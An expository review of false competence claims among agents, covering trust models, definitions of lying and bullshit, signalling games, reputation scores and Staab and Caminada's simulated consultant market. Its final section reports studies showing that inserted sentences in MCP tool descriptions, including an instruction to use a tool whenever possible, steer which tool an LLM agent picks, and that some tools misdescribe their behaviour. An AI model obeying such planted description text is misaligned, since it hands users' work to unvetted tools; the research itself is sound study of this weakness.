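# False claims of competence among agents: when they pay and what they do to trust

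## Claims of competence, trust and deception

False claims of competence are a hazard wherever one agent must hand a task to another that it cannot inspect. An agent, in the sense common to economics and computer science, is a program, person or firm that pursues its own goals and deals with others like it. Suppose a company's purchasing program cannot read Finnish and needs a Finnish supply contract translated into English. A translation service, also a program but run by another company, offers to do the job for a fixed fee and describes itself as an expert in legal Finnish. The purchasing program cannot examine the service's code or watch it work, so it must decide whether to accept using only the service's self-description and public record, in which 20 past customers reported a good experience and 5 a bad one.

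The description is a competence claim, meaning a stated or implied message that the speaker can do a task, or knows a subject, to a certain standard. Making the claim takes almost no effort compared with learning legal Finnish, so a service that can get hired on the claim alone has a reason to skip the learning. The computer scientist Jøsang (2009) writes that the trusting party wants to assess how dependable the other is, which he calls "assessment", while the trusted party wants to show its own competence in a positive light, which he calls "marketing".

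### Two beliefs behind trust

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the early research, defines trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says it will, even when it could gain by defecting. This definition is more about honesty than competence. A translator may fully intend to keep its promise and still translate a contract badly.

In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi base trust on two core beliefs, that the other agent is able to do the task and that it is willing to. They treat the two as largely independent. A translation service may be eager but bad at Finnish, or it may have excellent Finnish but send back a careless draft because it has already been paid. A false claim of competence changes the belief about ability, so it can deceive even a buyer who judges the seller's willingness perfectly.

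In their model, trust concerns a particular task. The buyer combines its estimates of the seller's ability, the seller's willingness and the outside conditions into a degree of trust, and delegates the task if that degree exceeds a threshold. In one illustration, the degree is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.55. With margins that thin, a modest exaggeration of ability is enough to win the job if the buyer believes it.

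Trust also does not carry over from one task to another. A patient may trust a doctor completely on medicine but ignore the same doctor's advice on which mechanic to use, because treating patients and judging mechanics are different abilities. Similarly, the 20 customers' satisfaction is good evidence only if they could tell a sound translation from a poor one.

### Lies, deception, bullshit and honest error

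An overclaim is a claim of competence that exceeds the speaker's real competence, whether or not the speaker knows it. Speakers who overclaim differ widely in what they believe and intend, and these differences affect which remedies can work.

Lying is the easiest case to define. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) gives each message an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states of the world. The message is a lie if the speaker believes the true state is outside that set. A service that says it has translated two hundred contracts is lying if it knows it has never handled one. Sobel deliberately leaves out the speaker's intentions so that one can identify a lie without a theory of how the audience will react. Many philosophers disagree. Heidenreich (2016) reviews their work in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*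 and requires an intent to deceive, since otherwise jokes and play-acting would count as lies. Both sides agree that the speaker's belief matters, and so do ordinary speakers. In an experiment by Coleman and Kay that Sobel cites, people rated eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker thought the statement false.

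Deception is communication that the speaker intends to cause or keep up a false belief in the hearer, and it doesn't require a lie. Suppose the service truthfully says that three law firms sent it their Finnish contracts last year, but leaves out that all three rejected the results. The buyer will make the usual assumption that the firms got usable translations back. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009), reserves the word "deception" for this selection of true information that will lead the hearer to a wrong conclusion. The broader usage also covers lies that aim to mislead and conduct without words. Heidenreich's example is an estate agent who dresses and behaves like a veteran in order to pass for one.

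A lie does not always deceive. Sobel's example is puffery, such as an inflated sales pitch or letter of recommendation that every reader knows to discount. If every translator calls itself "world-class" and every buyer takes this to mean "adequate", the claims are lies but the buyers' beliefs are accurate.

The third kind of overclaim is bullshit, which is speech meant to impress, made without regard to whether it is true. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On bullshit* (1988), which describes a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to mislead them about American history, but whether his statements are true hardly matters to him. Similarly, a translation service bullshits when it announces that it works "to court-certified standard" because the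 phrase sounds good, without having looked up what the standard requires, even if the claim turns out to be accurate.

*Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) recounts that Frankfurt first set bullshit apart from lying but later accepted that one statement can be both. His example was an advertiser who writes whatever sells and also happens to know that it is false. Stokke and Fallis explore a test under which speakers are bullshitting if they would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, whether or not they believed it. A seller who claims expertise only to get the job, and would do so either way, is a bullshitter by this test even when the seller is also lying. Much commercial boasting is probably both bullshit and lying.

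The remaining case is the sincere overclaim. A translation service might test itself on newspaper articles, do well, and honestly but wrongly conclude that it can handle contracts. It doesn't intend to mislead, but the buyer gets the same bad translation as if the service had lied. There is little reason to think this case is rare. Claims of competence are claims about oneself, and Batista (2020), in *On Bullshit*, quotes the end of Frankfurt's essay, where Frankfurt denies that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth for a person to know.

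Caminada tried to turn these distinctions into logic. Agent A lies about a proposition p if A utters p and knows that p is false. A bullshits if A utters p, does not know that p is true and does not know that p is false:

- lie: utters(p) and K(not p)
- bullshit: utters(p) and not K(p) and not K(not p)

Here K stands for "A knows that". Under the second formula, the service that sincerely but wrongly believes it has contract skills is bullshitting, even though it cares about the truth. It doesn't know that it has the skills, because nobody can know a falsehood, and it doesn't know that it lacks them either. Heidenreich restates the formula with belief in place of knowledge, which excludes the sincere service because it believes what it says. Caminada's later paper with Sakama and Herzig, *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2015), also uses a logic of belief and intention.

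Caminada acknowledged that a yes-or-no notion of knowledge was too crude here. For claims that nobody can check yet, he proposed measuring a speaker's knowledge by how well the speaker can defend the claim against objections, which makes bullshit a matter of degree. If two analysts predict that a bank will fail, but only one has considered the finance minister's promise of a rescue and worked out that the state cannot afford it, that analyst's prediction is less bullshit than the other's.

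His more useful contribution concerns incentives. A financial adviser who earns commission on the products that clients buy gains if clients believe that product X is the one for them, and so has a motive to lie or, more likely, to mislead with selected truths. An hourly fee removes that motive but rewards another form of dishonesty, pretending to be knowledgeable. Clients pay for advice because they know little about the subject, so they cannot measure the advice's quality. An adviser can therefore keep earning the fee by appearing knowledgeable, and save the time and money that becoming knowledgeable would take. Staab and Caminada, in *On the Profitability of Incompetence*, went on to simulate when this saving outweighs the damage to an adviser's reputation.

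### Senders, receivers and hidden types

Economists study claims of competence with a simple model. A sender has a hidden type, which it knows and the receiver does not. Here, that type is the sender's ability. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver hears it, revises its beliefs and acts. *From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, uses different terms for the same situation. The qualities that matter are krypta (hidden things), which the receiver must infer from manifesta (observable signs).

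In the translation example, half the services are competent and half are not, and each service knows which type it is. The fee is 100, and a translation is worth 150 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad.

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and nobody verifies them. Every service wants the fee, so every service claims to be an expert. Because competent and incompetent services make the same claim, it carries no information, and the buyer has only its prior odds to go on. If hiring at random has an expected value of 75 and a price of 100, the buyer hires nobody. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of service send the same message and no party gains by changing its behavior alone. A directory in which any agent can list any skill has the same structure.

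By Sobel's definitions, the incompetent services in this market lie but deceive no one, because the buyer's beliefs stay the same whatever it hears. The harm is that the buyer goes without a translation worth 150 to it, and the competent services go without work they could have done well. Counting deceived buyers would miss this harm.

Cheap talk can be credible. If an incompetent service would lose money on a job it couldn't finish, it would have its own reason to admit that it couldn't do the work, and the buyer could believe it. Its claims become unreliable when it would gain from being hired anyway, because the buyer wants a competent service.

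Now suppose services can earn a certificate by passing an examination in legal Finnish. Passing costs a competent service 20 in time and fees, while an incompetent one would have to spend 120 on cramming. If buyers hire only certified services, and a hired service earns 100, only the competent service gains by taking the exam. The certificate is a costly signal, a message that costs an incompetent sender more than a competent one. The outcome is a separating equilibrium, in which the types send different messages and the buyer can tell them apart. This works only if the difference in cost is large enough. If leaked exam papers cut the cost of cramming to 60, both types will want the certificate and buyers can no longer use it to distinguish them.

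Even when separation works, it is wasteful. The competent services each spend 20 to prove their ability, which they would not do if buyers could see it directly. Sobel calls such behaviour a charade, although it does not deceive buyers, who end up with accurate beliefs.

Markets can also settle between these two outcomes, and deception occurs when they do. Suppose all the competent services and half of the incompetent ones claim to be experts, while the remaining incompetent services admit to being beginners. A buyer who hears "expert" should conclude that the speaker is competent with probability two thirds, which is correct on average. But when an incompetent service says "expert", the buyer gives the truth a probability of only one third, whereas "beginner" would have made the buyer certain of it. Sobel counts a message as deceptive when another available message would have left the receiver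 closer to the truth, in the sense that the message sent mixes in extra weight on false possibilities. By that standard, even a perfectly rational buyer who knows exactly how often services lie still gets deceived in individual dealings.

Receivers can also screen agents by setting tests that tell the competent from the incompetent. Caminada suggests that a client who is not an expert may still know one small part of the field well enough to check the adviser's work there. For example, readers of a magazine on world politics can check what it prints about their own country. The weakness of this method is that advisers can learn which parts their clients know. Caminada found one such magazine opening an article with the "Chinese saying" about living in interesting times, which is not actually Chinese. The error was fairly safe because most of the readers were Western, and he doubts that the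 magazine would have risked the same mistake with an English proverb.

### The reputation score

Where talk is cheap and tests are weak, a buyer falls back on the record. A reputation score is a public number that someone computes from past good and bad experiences with an agent. A simple and well-founded version comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If G counts the good experiences and B the bad ones, the score is

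(G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

The added 1 and 2 follow from assuming that, before any dealings, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After G successes and B failures, the probabilities of the possible success rates form a curve called a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean. A newcomer scores 0.5. The translation service with 20 good reports and 5 bad ones scores 21/27, or 0.78, slightly below its raw success share of 0.80.

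A single score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Jøsang and Ismail work through a record of 7 good outcomes and 1 bad, which scores 0.8 and ranks above the translation service. But the standard deviation for this record is about 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the translation service's longer record. A buyer who picks the higher score will therefore sometimes choose a provider that has had a few lucky results over one with a long, solid history.

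A new service starts at 0.5, so if buyers demand 0.75 it fails the test however good it is, and its claim is the only evidence it can offer. If its first job goes badly, its score falls to 0.33, and it would do better to register again under a new name and return to 0.5. The same holds for any agent with more bad reports than good. Ramchurn and colleagues list this kind of re-entry among the standing problems of open systems, where agents come and go freely, as do Jøsang and Ismail.

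The biggest assumption is that customers can judge what they received. The counts G and B record whether the customer was satisfied. Jøsang and Ismail hold that a reputation is always somebody's view of an agent and that no objective version exists. The difference between satisfaction and quality is small for parcels, which either arrive or don't. For a contract translated from a language the customer cannot read, "good" may mean only that the English was fluent and came on time. Such a translation is what economists call a credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it.

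Undetected failures can rank an incompetent service above a competent one. Suppose an incompetent service botches 60 of every 100 jobs, and its customers notice one botched job in four and rate everything else as good. The detection probability, the chance per job that an overclaim is found out and recorded, is then 15 per cent. After 100 jobs the service has 85 good ratings and 15 bad ones, for a score of 0.84. A competent rival botches only 20 jobs in 100, but its customers read Finnish and catch every mistake, so its score is 0.79.

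## Consultants who profit from staying ill-informed

In 2010, Staab and Caminada studied a simulated market in which 128 consultants sell advice to 1,024 clients, to find out when an adviser gains by not acquiring real expertise. Some consultants keep up with everything new in their field, while the others learn only enough to stay ahead of their clients. In many versions of the market, the ill-informed consultants earn more, even though every client rates them honestly and shares the rating with everyone else.

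### Being informed without being right

In their simulation, Staab and Caminada adopt Caminada's earlier measure of competence, which is how well an adviser can defend a claim against objections. They use it because it is often impossible to check whether advice is true. Nobody can yet check a forecast of global temperature in 2050 or a pension fund's long-term investment strategy, and experts in such fields may reach the end of their careers before anyone can tell whether they were right.

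They illustrate this with the case of the failing bank, which they call Hortis, and three arguments about it:

- A: Hortis is about to go bankrupt, because it put so much money into mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will rescue Hortis, because the finance minister has promised to.
- C: The state cannot afford a rescue.

Argument B attacks A, and C attacks B. A reasonable person accepts an argument only after rejecting everything that attacks it, and rejects an argument only if some accepted argument attacks it. Nothing attacks C, so a reasonable person who knows all three arguments accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. Bob knows all three, while Alex knows only A. Both predict bankruptcy, but only Bob can answer a critic who mentions the minister's promise.

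Staab and Caminada compare two people who disagree by pooling their arguments and seeing whose position survives. When two people agree, one is at least as informed as the other if he can defend the position against every critic the other can. Suppose Charles knows A and B, and so expects a rescue. Pooling his arguments with Alex's confirms Charles's view, so Charles counts as better informed than Alex, even though C shows that Charles's conclusion is wrong. Staab and Caminada admit that this is controversial, but defend it by comparison with Newton, who was better informed than his predecessors even though later scientists attacked his work. Under this definition, a client can hire the better informed of two advisers and get the worse conclusion.

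### How the simulated market works

The simulator replaces the three arguments about Hortis with one long chain, in which every argument defeats the one before it:

A1 ← A2 ← A3 ← A4 ← ...

Each further argument in the chain reverses the verdict on A1, so someone who knows an odd number of arguments accepts A1 and someone who knows an even number rejects it. Every round adds a fixed number of new arguments to the end of the chain, which represents the progress of research. Consultants can buy arguments at a constant cost each, but only in order and without gaps, so being better informed means having got further along the chain.

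Each client looks for advice once a round. The consultant wants to appear knowledgeable but also to have something left to sell next time, so it reveals as little as it can while still persuading the client of its own view. If the client knows 10 arguments and the consultant knows 40, the consultant reveals arguments 11 and 12. If the client knows 11, argument 12 is enough. The client remembers these arguments and is harder to impress in the next round.

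Under this rule, a consultant who knows 40 arguments gives a client who has 10 exactly the same advice as a consultant who knows 12 would. The other 28 arguments stay unsold, so the client can't find out what they are worth and the better consultant can't charge for them separately.

Consultants follow one of two strategies:

- A well-informed consultant buys every new argument as soon as it becomes available.
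- An ill-informed consultant buys nothing until it meets a client who knows as much as it does, or more, either before or after the consultation. It then buys two arguments.

A client who learns something pays and records a good experience. If the consultant turns out to know no more than the client, the client pays nothing, records a bad experience and picks another consultant. A short description of an earlier version, Staab and Caminada's *Simulating Knowledge and Dishonesty in a Client-Consultant Setting*, connects the ill-informed strategy with Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. The connection is fair, because an ill-informed consultant has no stake in whether the client accepts or rejects A1 and only needs to look as if it knows.

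Each consultant sets its price to recover its costs plus a margin:

p = (1 + δ) × E / S

Here E is the consultant's total spending on arguments so far, S is the number of consultations clients have paid for, and δ is the profit margin (0.1 means 10 per cent). The price cannot exceed the cost of one argument, on the reasoning that no client would pay a consultant more than the information costs.

Clients compare consultants on price and reputation. A consultant's cheapness, c, is the lowest price in the market divided by the consultant's own price, so the cheapest consultant has a cheapness of 1. Its reputation, r, is its beta reputation score divided by the highest score in the market. Its attractiveness is

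a = αc + (1 − α)r

where α is the weight that clients give to price. At α = 0 clients look only at reputation, and at α = 1 they look only at price. The simulator then rescales these values and uses them as odds in a lottery, so an unattractive consultant still gets some clients.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an argument costs 1 and the margin is 10 per cent. Like the translation service, the ill-informed consultant has a rating record of 20 good reports and 5 bad ones.

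| | Ill-informed | Well-informed |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments bought | 10 | 40 |
| Good and bad consultations | 20 and 5 | 40 and 0 |
| Price | 0.55 | 1 (1.10 before the cap) |
| Cheapness, c | 1 | 0.55 |
| Reputation score | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Reputation relative to the best, r | 0.80 | 1 |

If a client gives price a weight of α and reputation a weight of 1 − α, the ill-informed consultant's attractiveness is α + 0.80(1 − α) and the well-informed consultant's is 0.55α + (1 − α). The two are equal when α is about 0.31, so a client who gives price at least a third of the weight prefers the ill-informed consultant. If price and reputation count equally, the ill-informed consultant scores 0.90 and the well-informed consultant scores 0.78.

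The ill-informed consultant's lower price usually outweighs the damage to its reputation, because failure is penalised only mildly. It disappointed one client in five, which lowered its relative reputation by only a fifth. Because it bought a quarter as many arguments, it can charge 45 per cent less. Clients give the price difference more weight unless they care much more about reputation than about price.

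The cap also hurts the well-informed consultant. If both had charged these prices from the start, the ill-informed consultant would have taken in 11 against costs of 10. The well-informed one, despite a perfect record, would have taken in 40 against costs of 40 and made no profit.

### When staying ill-informed pays

Staab and Caminada simulated the market with 2, 4, 6 or 8 new arguments a round, 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the consultants ill-informed, and profit margins of 10 or 50 per cent. All consultants began with two arguments. For each combination of settings, they varied α from 0 to 1 and averaged the profits over repeated runs.

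The speed at which knowledge changes had the clearest effect, because the selling rule lets a client learn at most two arguments a round, however fast knowledge changes. An ill-informed consultant therefore needs to learn only roughly two arguments a round to keep up with its clients, while a well-informed one has to keep up with the field.

The strategy did badly with two new arguments a round, because the ill-informed consultants saved little and sometimes disappointed clients. With a 10 per cent margin, they earned very little over parts of the range of α and lost money at some values. Staab and Caminada traced the losses to the consultants' poor reputation, many unpaid consultations and prices hardly lower than their rivals'.

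A well-informed consultant's costs rise as more new arguments appear each round. With the average of eight clients, it would charge about 0.28 when two arguments appear each round, 0.55 at four and 0.83 at six. An ill-informed consultant with the same number of clients could stay near 0.28 throughout. In practice, clients move to the cheaper consultant, so the well-informed one must spread its costs over fewer consultations and raise its price, which drives away more clients. Meanwhile, the ill-informed consultants see clients more regularly, so they have a better idea of what clients know and fail less often.

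At eight new arguments a round, well-informed consultants lost money at every value of α, even when clients ignored price altogether. Only 10 per cent of the consultants were ill-informed. This result depends heavily on two fixed settings, the number of clients per consultant and the cap on price. With eight clients per consultant, each paying at most the cost of one argument, the average consultant can take in no more than 8 a round, and a well-informed consultant spends exactly 8. It can make a profit only by attracting more than eight clients. A wider profit margin wouldn't help, because the price is already at the cap. If each consultant had sixteen clients, the well-informed could cover the same costs at half the price. Staab and Caminada kept the numbers of clients and consultants fixed, so their runs don't show how well the result would hold with more clients per consultant.

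Ill-informed consultants generally did better relative to well-informed ones when clients cared more about price, as the worked example suggests. They also did relatively better when there were more of them, provided that knowledge did not change too slowly. With four new arguments a round and clients who cared mostly about price, well-informed consultants lost more as the ill-informed share rose. Each ill-informed consultant also earned slightly less, because more of them were dividing the same business, but their lead over the well-informed grew.

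An exception occurred when knowledge changed slowly and most consultants were ill-informed. As the ill-informed share grew in markets with two new arguments a round, the two groups' profits converged if clients were reputation-minded. If clients were fairly price-minded, with α around 0.8, the profits moved in different directions and well-informed consultants became more attractive on average. Staab and Caminada write that they have no exact explanation for this. In one of these markets, with 90 per cent of consultants ill-informed and α at 0.95, both groups lost money because the price cap kept them from recovering their costs.

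Raising the profit margin from 10 to 50 per cent tended to widen the gap between the two strategies, whichever was ahead. When every consultant began with four arguments instead of two, the ill-informed earned more in all cases, presumably because they started further ahead of their clients.

### Honest ratings of something clients cannot judge

Staab and Caminada made the reputation system as good as they could, so that ill-informed consultants would find it hard to survive. Clients report all their experiences honestly to every other client, and they all combine ratings in the same way. No one posts fake reviews or smears a rival.

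Clients can report whether a consultant knew something they didn't, but they can't tell whether the consultant knew everything an expert should. An ill-informed consultant who always knew one more argument than the client would therefore have a perfect record, no matter how far the field had moved on.

Bad ratings are mostly accurate. When at least three new arguments appear each round, well-informed consultants are always ahead of their clients, so a bad experience can only come from an ill-informed consultant. When only two appear, a client who already knows everything may occasionally give a bad rating to a consultant who is fully up to date. Good ratings are misleading because clients give the same one to a fully up-to-date consultant and to one who has barely kept ahead of them. Collecting more ratings of this kind, or checking that they are honest, would not distinguish the two consultants.

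Caminada described the adviser's side of this before the simulator existed. Besides learning what clients can check, advisers can protect themselves by staying close to the general opinion. An adviser who is wrong along with everyone else can say that nobody could have known, an excuse that isn't available to one who is wrong alone. Caminada expects advisers to repeat well-known arguments and neglect the rest, until most people share a view without realizing how poorly informed it is.

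Caminada's example comes from his work with a non-profit organization concerned with oil depletion. Officials often told him that proven reserves would last 40 years, a figure based on data reported by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. In the 1980s OPEC had tied each member's production quota to its reported reserves, which gave members a reason to inflate them, and there was no independent audit. Iraq raised its figure to 100 billion barrels and later added an eighth. Almost everyone Caminada met knew the 40-year argument, but almost nobody knew the objection to it, which came from a small group of independent geologists. This is one campaigner's recollection, and he has no measure of how common the pattern is. He grants that the officials were rational in a way, because they could not assess the objection themselves and so relied on the prevailing opinion, hoping that better-informed people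 had shaped it.

Ill-informed consultants may protect one another from discovery once their number passes some critical mass. Staab and Caminada (2009) argue in *Assessing the Impact of Informedness on a Consultant's Profit* that clients need good advice to recognize bad advice. As more consultants stay ill-informed, clients find it harder to get the knowledge that would expose them. The lower risk of discovery gives the remaining consultants a reason to stay ill-informed too.

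This is plausible for real markets, but the simulations support it only indirectly. In the 2009 runs, a larger share of ill-informed consultants made the ill-informed strategy profitable at lower values of α, and the 2010 results were mostly similar. However, a client in the simulator learns the same one or two arguments from a good consultant as from a mediocre one, so good consultants do little to make clients more discerning. Staab and Caminada attribute the well-informed consultants' losses in the 2010 runs to price competition. The consultants also can't change strategy in response to what others do, so the runs cannot show a market tipping from mostly competent to mostly incompetent.

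### Letting clients re-judge old advice

A client who can't judge advice when they receive it may be able to judge it later, after other consultants have given their views. The 2009 report tested a reputation system based on these later judgments, R2, against a basic system, R1, in which clients recorded only whether the consultant knew more than they did.

Under R2, each client assumes that the latest argument it has received is correct. It then rescores every consultant who has advised it, adding a point if the advice agrees with that argument and subtracting one if it conflicts. In the chain, two arguments conflict if one is odd-numbered and the other even-numbered. As under R1, a consultant also loses a point for knowing no more than the client.

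Whether this helped depended on whether the number of new arguments each round was even or odd, which has little to do with competence. If it was even, the well-informed consultants were always on the same side of the question. They never contradicted one another over time, and lost points for their old advice only when the client's latest consultant was ill-informed and on the other side. Their profits were much higher than under R1, and the ill-informed consultants' profits were much lower. If the number was odd, the state of the art changed sides every round, and the well-informed consultants changed with it. Clients looking back saw them contradict themselves and marked them down.

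R2 punished experts for changing their minds when the evidence changed. This is a serious defect in a fast-moving field, where competence is most expensive and most needs protection. In many settings, ill-informed consultants still earned more. Staab and Caminada returned to the idea in 2010, suggesting as a possible improvement that clients allow for how much the world might have changed since they received the advice. They also noted that this correction would be unfair whenever the client's current belief is wrong.

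R2 would probably have made little difference in the 2010 simulator, where every consultant starts with two arguments, the well-informed add an even number each round, and the ill-informed buy two at a time. With those settings, everyone should end up on the same side. The ill-informed consultants would reach the same conclusion as the experts from outdated reasoning, so a client looking for contradictions would find none. For the same reason, the 2010 profits don't measure how much bad advice harms the people who follow it.

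Staab and Caminada set the 2009 results aside in their later paper because they considered its new formulas for price and reputation more reasonable. They had good grounds. The 2009 reputation score was the number of good experiences minus the number of bad ones, which rewarded volume. A consultant with 100 good and 50 bad experiences would score higher than one with 40 good and none bad. The old formula for price also always gave the cheapest consultant a 1 and the most expensive a 0, even if their prices barely differed.

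The change in formulas altered some of the findings. In the 2009 runs with R1, half of the consultants ill-informed and a 50 per cent margin, the ill-informed strategy was better from α = 0.45 upward when two arguments appeared each round, but the well-informed did better at every α when three or four appeared. This contradicts the 2010 finding that faster-moving knowledge favors the ill-informed. In the 2009 runs with R1, the well-informed also did better whenever clients chose by reputation alone, but in the fastest 2010 market such clients no longer protected them from losses. The 2010 results deserve more weight because the newer formulas are more sensible, though the exact thresholds clearly depend on how clients turn prices and ratings into a choice. In both versions, incompetence can be profitable even when ratings are honest, and price-minded clients generally make this more likely.

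### The limits of the model

Nobody in the simulator adapts. A well-informed consultant who loses money every round keeps buying every argument and never goes bankrupt. No consultant cuts its price to win clients, because the pricing formula uses only past costs. An ill-informed consultant can't study harder after a run of bad ratings. These restrictions could bias the comparison either way. Staab and Caminada point out that a clever ill-informed consultant would do better than the simple one in the model. But a clever well-informed consultant might stop buying arguments that no client will need for years.

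The clients are just as rigid, since they all give price the same weight and never change it. If clients varied, those who cared about reputation might support a few excellent consultants while the rest bought cheap advice. Staab and Caminada suggest drawing each client's α from a distribution and letting clients change it over time, but they did neither.

Clients in the model also see a low price only as an advantage. Caminada himself gives a reason to doubt this, since people who cannot assess a lawyer may choose the one with the highest fee, assuming that others in the market know something they don't. If consultants' clients thought the same way, an ill-informed consultant would gain by charging more, and what it saved on arguments would go into profit instead of lower prices. The high fee would then itself be a claim of competence, and an unfounded one if nobody in the market can judge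 quality.

Staab and Caminada arranged the arguments in a chain. They thought a branching tree would be more natural in some ways, but did not expect it to change the results much. A chain makes it easy to compare any two consultants, because either one has got further along it or they are level. Real experts often know different things, so it may not be obvious which of them knows more.

Later work on the model dealt largely with this problem. Podlaszewski (2012), in *Argumentation as non-monotonic logic formalism in Analyzing Market Irrationality*, describes a project at the University of Luxembourg to simulate how whole markets become ill-informed. He calls the 2010 simulator a prototype and its results preliminary. A report for the same project, Caminada's *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness* (2011), explains that a criterion for which agents really know more is needed before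 anyone can ask whether those agents also earn more.

No satisfactory criterion emerged. The workshop paper that followed in 2015, Caminada and Sakama's *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*, examines three candidates. One compares the arguments each person knows that bear directly or indirectly on the question. But this can rank someone who has heard a worthless rumor on television above someone who hasn't but could refute it at once.

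Another candidate is, in substance, the 2010 definition, which pools people's arguments. It can give the wrong result even for Alex and Bob. Suppose that a fourth analyst knows that a foreign lender has offered the state enough money for a rescue, but hasn't heard of the minister's promise. If we pool this analyst's arguments with Bob's, the news about the lender defeats C, which revives B, and Bob has to give up his prediction. Pooling them with Alex's arguments changes nothing, because Alex has never heard of a rescue and so has no argument that the news could affect. Since Alex can hold his position against a critic who defeats Bob, the definition implies that Bob is not at least as informed as Alex, although Bob knows everything that Alex knows.

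Caminada and Sakama show that the same definition can also rank three people inconsistently. The second is better informed than the first and the third better informed than the second, yet the third is not better informed than the first. A client who wanted to hire the best-informed adviser could not rely on such a ranking. The arithmetic of the 2010 simulator still holds, because its chain guarantees a consistent order, but the results are harder to apply to advisers who each know different things. *Some Open Issues in Argumentation and KR* (Caminada, 2018) still listed the use of argumentation to model justified belief as an open problem.

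The remaining candidate is to let two advisers debate and count the winner as better informed. This is the most practical option, because a client could apply it without knowing what either adviser is thinking. But it can reward bluffing. Caminada and Sakama describe a debater who defends a claim in good faith until the opponent raises an objection the debater hadn't heard before. The debater has one reply left and knows an argument that defeats it, but gives the reply anyway, hoping the opponent doesn't know that argument. The opponent doesn't, so has no answer and loses.

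## An agent directory where any skill can be claimed

The clients in Staab and Caminada's market could consult honest ratings. An agent run by a large language model often has less information when it picks a tool or another agent. Two widely used protocols let providers describe their skills in their own words, and neither has a standard field for evidence that the descriptions are true.

### What a listing contains

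The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a language model call tools that run on other people's servers. The model receives a list of tools, picks one and sends it the inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 version of the specification, allows a listing to include a name, a title, a description, icons, schemas for the inputs and outputs, and annotations. The schemas specify only the format, so a weather tool that returns 72 degrees for every city would satisfy its output schema.

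The annotations come closest to describing how a tool behaves. They cover whether it only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems, but not how often it gets the right result. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a flag is to a client that can't trust it. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from unknown servers, but a server can still declare itself read-only and then delete files.

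The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, does the same job for whole agents. Each agent publishes a card with its name, provider, version and skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviors that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but it doesn't require providers to state how likely success is or how they know. A skill entry has fields only for an identifier, name, description, keywords, example requests, data formats and security requirements. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation lists one skill, with the full description "Say hi."

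Providers can sign their cards cryptographically. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a valid signature proves nobody has altered the card, but the caller must still decide whether to trust the organization that signed it. The signature doesn't show that the skills claimed on the card are real. Both protocols allow custom fields, where a provider could put test results, but ordinary clients ignore fields they don't recognize.

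Many listings already misdescribe their tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 17,030 tools. The model flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, found on 35 per cent of the servers. The most common fault, in 35 per cent of the flagged tools, was claiming a function that the code lacks. One tool's description said it would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order to a financial exchange, but the code submitted the order directly.

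The count is probably too high. In a hand-checked sample, the detector wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions. If that error rate held throughout, about a third of the 1,907 would be false alarms, which would still leave hundreds of overclaims. The method also only finds functions that are missing altogether, so a translation tool that translates badly would pass.

### How wording changes selection

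A model choosing between tools cannot see their code, so it relies on their listings. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the description alone matters. For each of 258 user requests, they offered the model two copies of the one tool that could handle it, with an extra sentence in one copy's description. They ran each pair in both orders, because models favor the tool listed first.

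The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model used each copy correctly, with the edited copy first. A model could use both copies, so the two figures can add up to more than 100.

| Added claim | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, with an instruction to use it whenever possible | 78.3 and 10.5 | 66.9 and 8.5 |
| Most effective | 79.5 and 18.0 | 58.1 and 18.2 |
| Actively maintained | 79.7 and 18.6 | 47.7 and 27.1 |
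| Developed by Google | 66.7 and 46.5 | 37.4 and 37.6 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9 and 45.0 | 38.2 and 37.8 |

The first claim is partly an order, which a language model might obey. The second is only a claim of competence, and it is false because the two copies were identical. It still increased use of the tool more than fourfold with GPT-4.1 and more than threefold with Qwen. Combining several edits gave the tool more than eleven times as much use as the original. Users lost little in this experiment because either copy would do the job, but in a real directory the same sentence could move work from a good tool to a bad one.

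Other evidence suggests that boasting matters less. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which of several equivalent services a model selects. The meaning of the description mattered most. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, though it may have been milder than the sentences that Faghih and colleagues inserted. Further training on text about one service also made a model choose it more often, which would give providers another way to win work without improving.

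A good description helps a server get chosen even when it contains no boasts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, had models choose among functionally equivalent servers. A server whose description met their quality standard was chosen 72 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 20 per cent. An incompetent provider can write a clear, complete description as easily as a competent one can.

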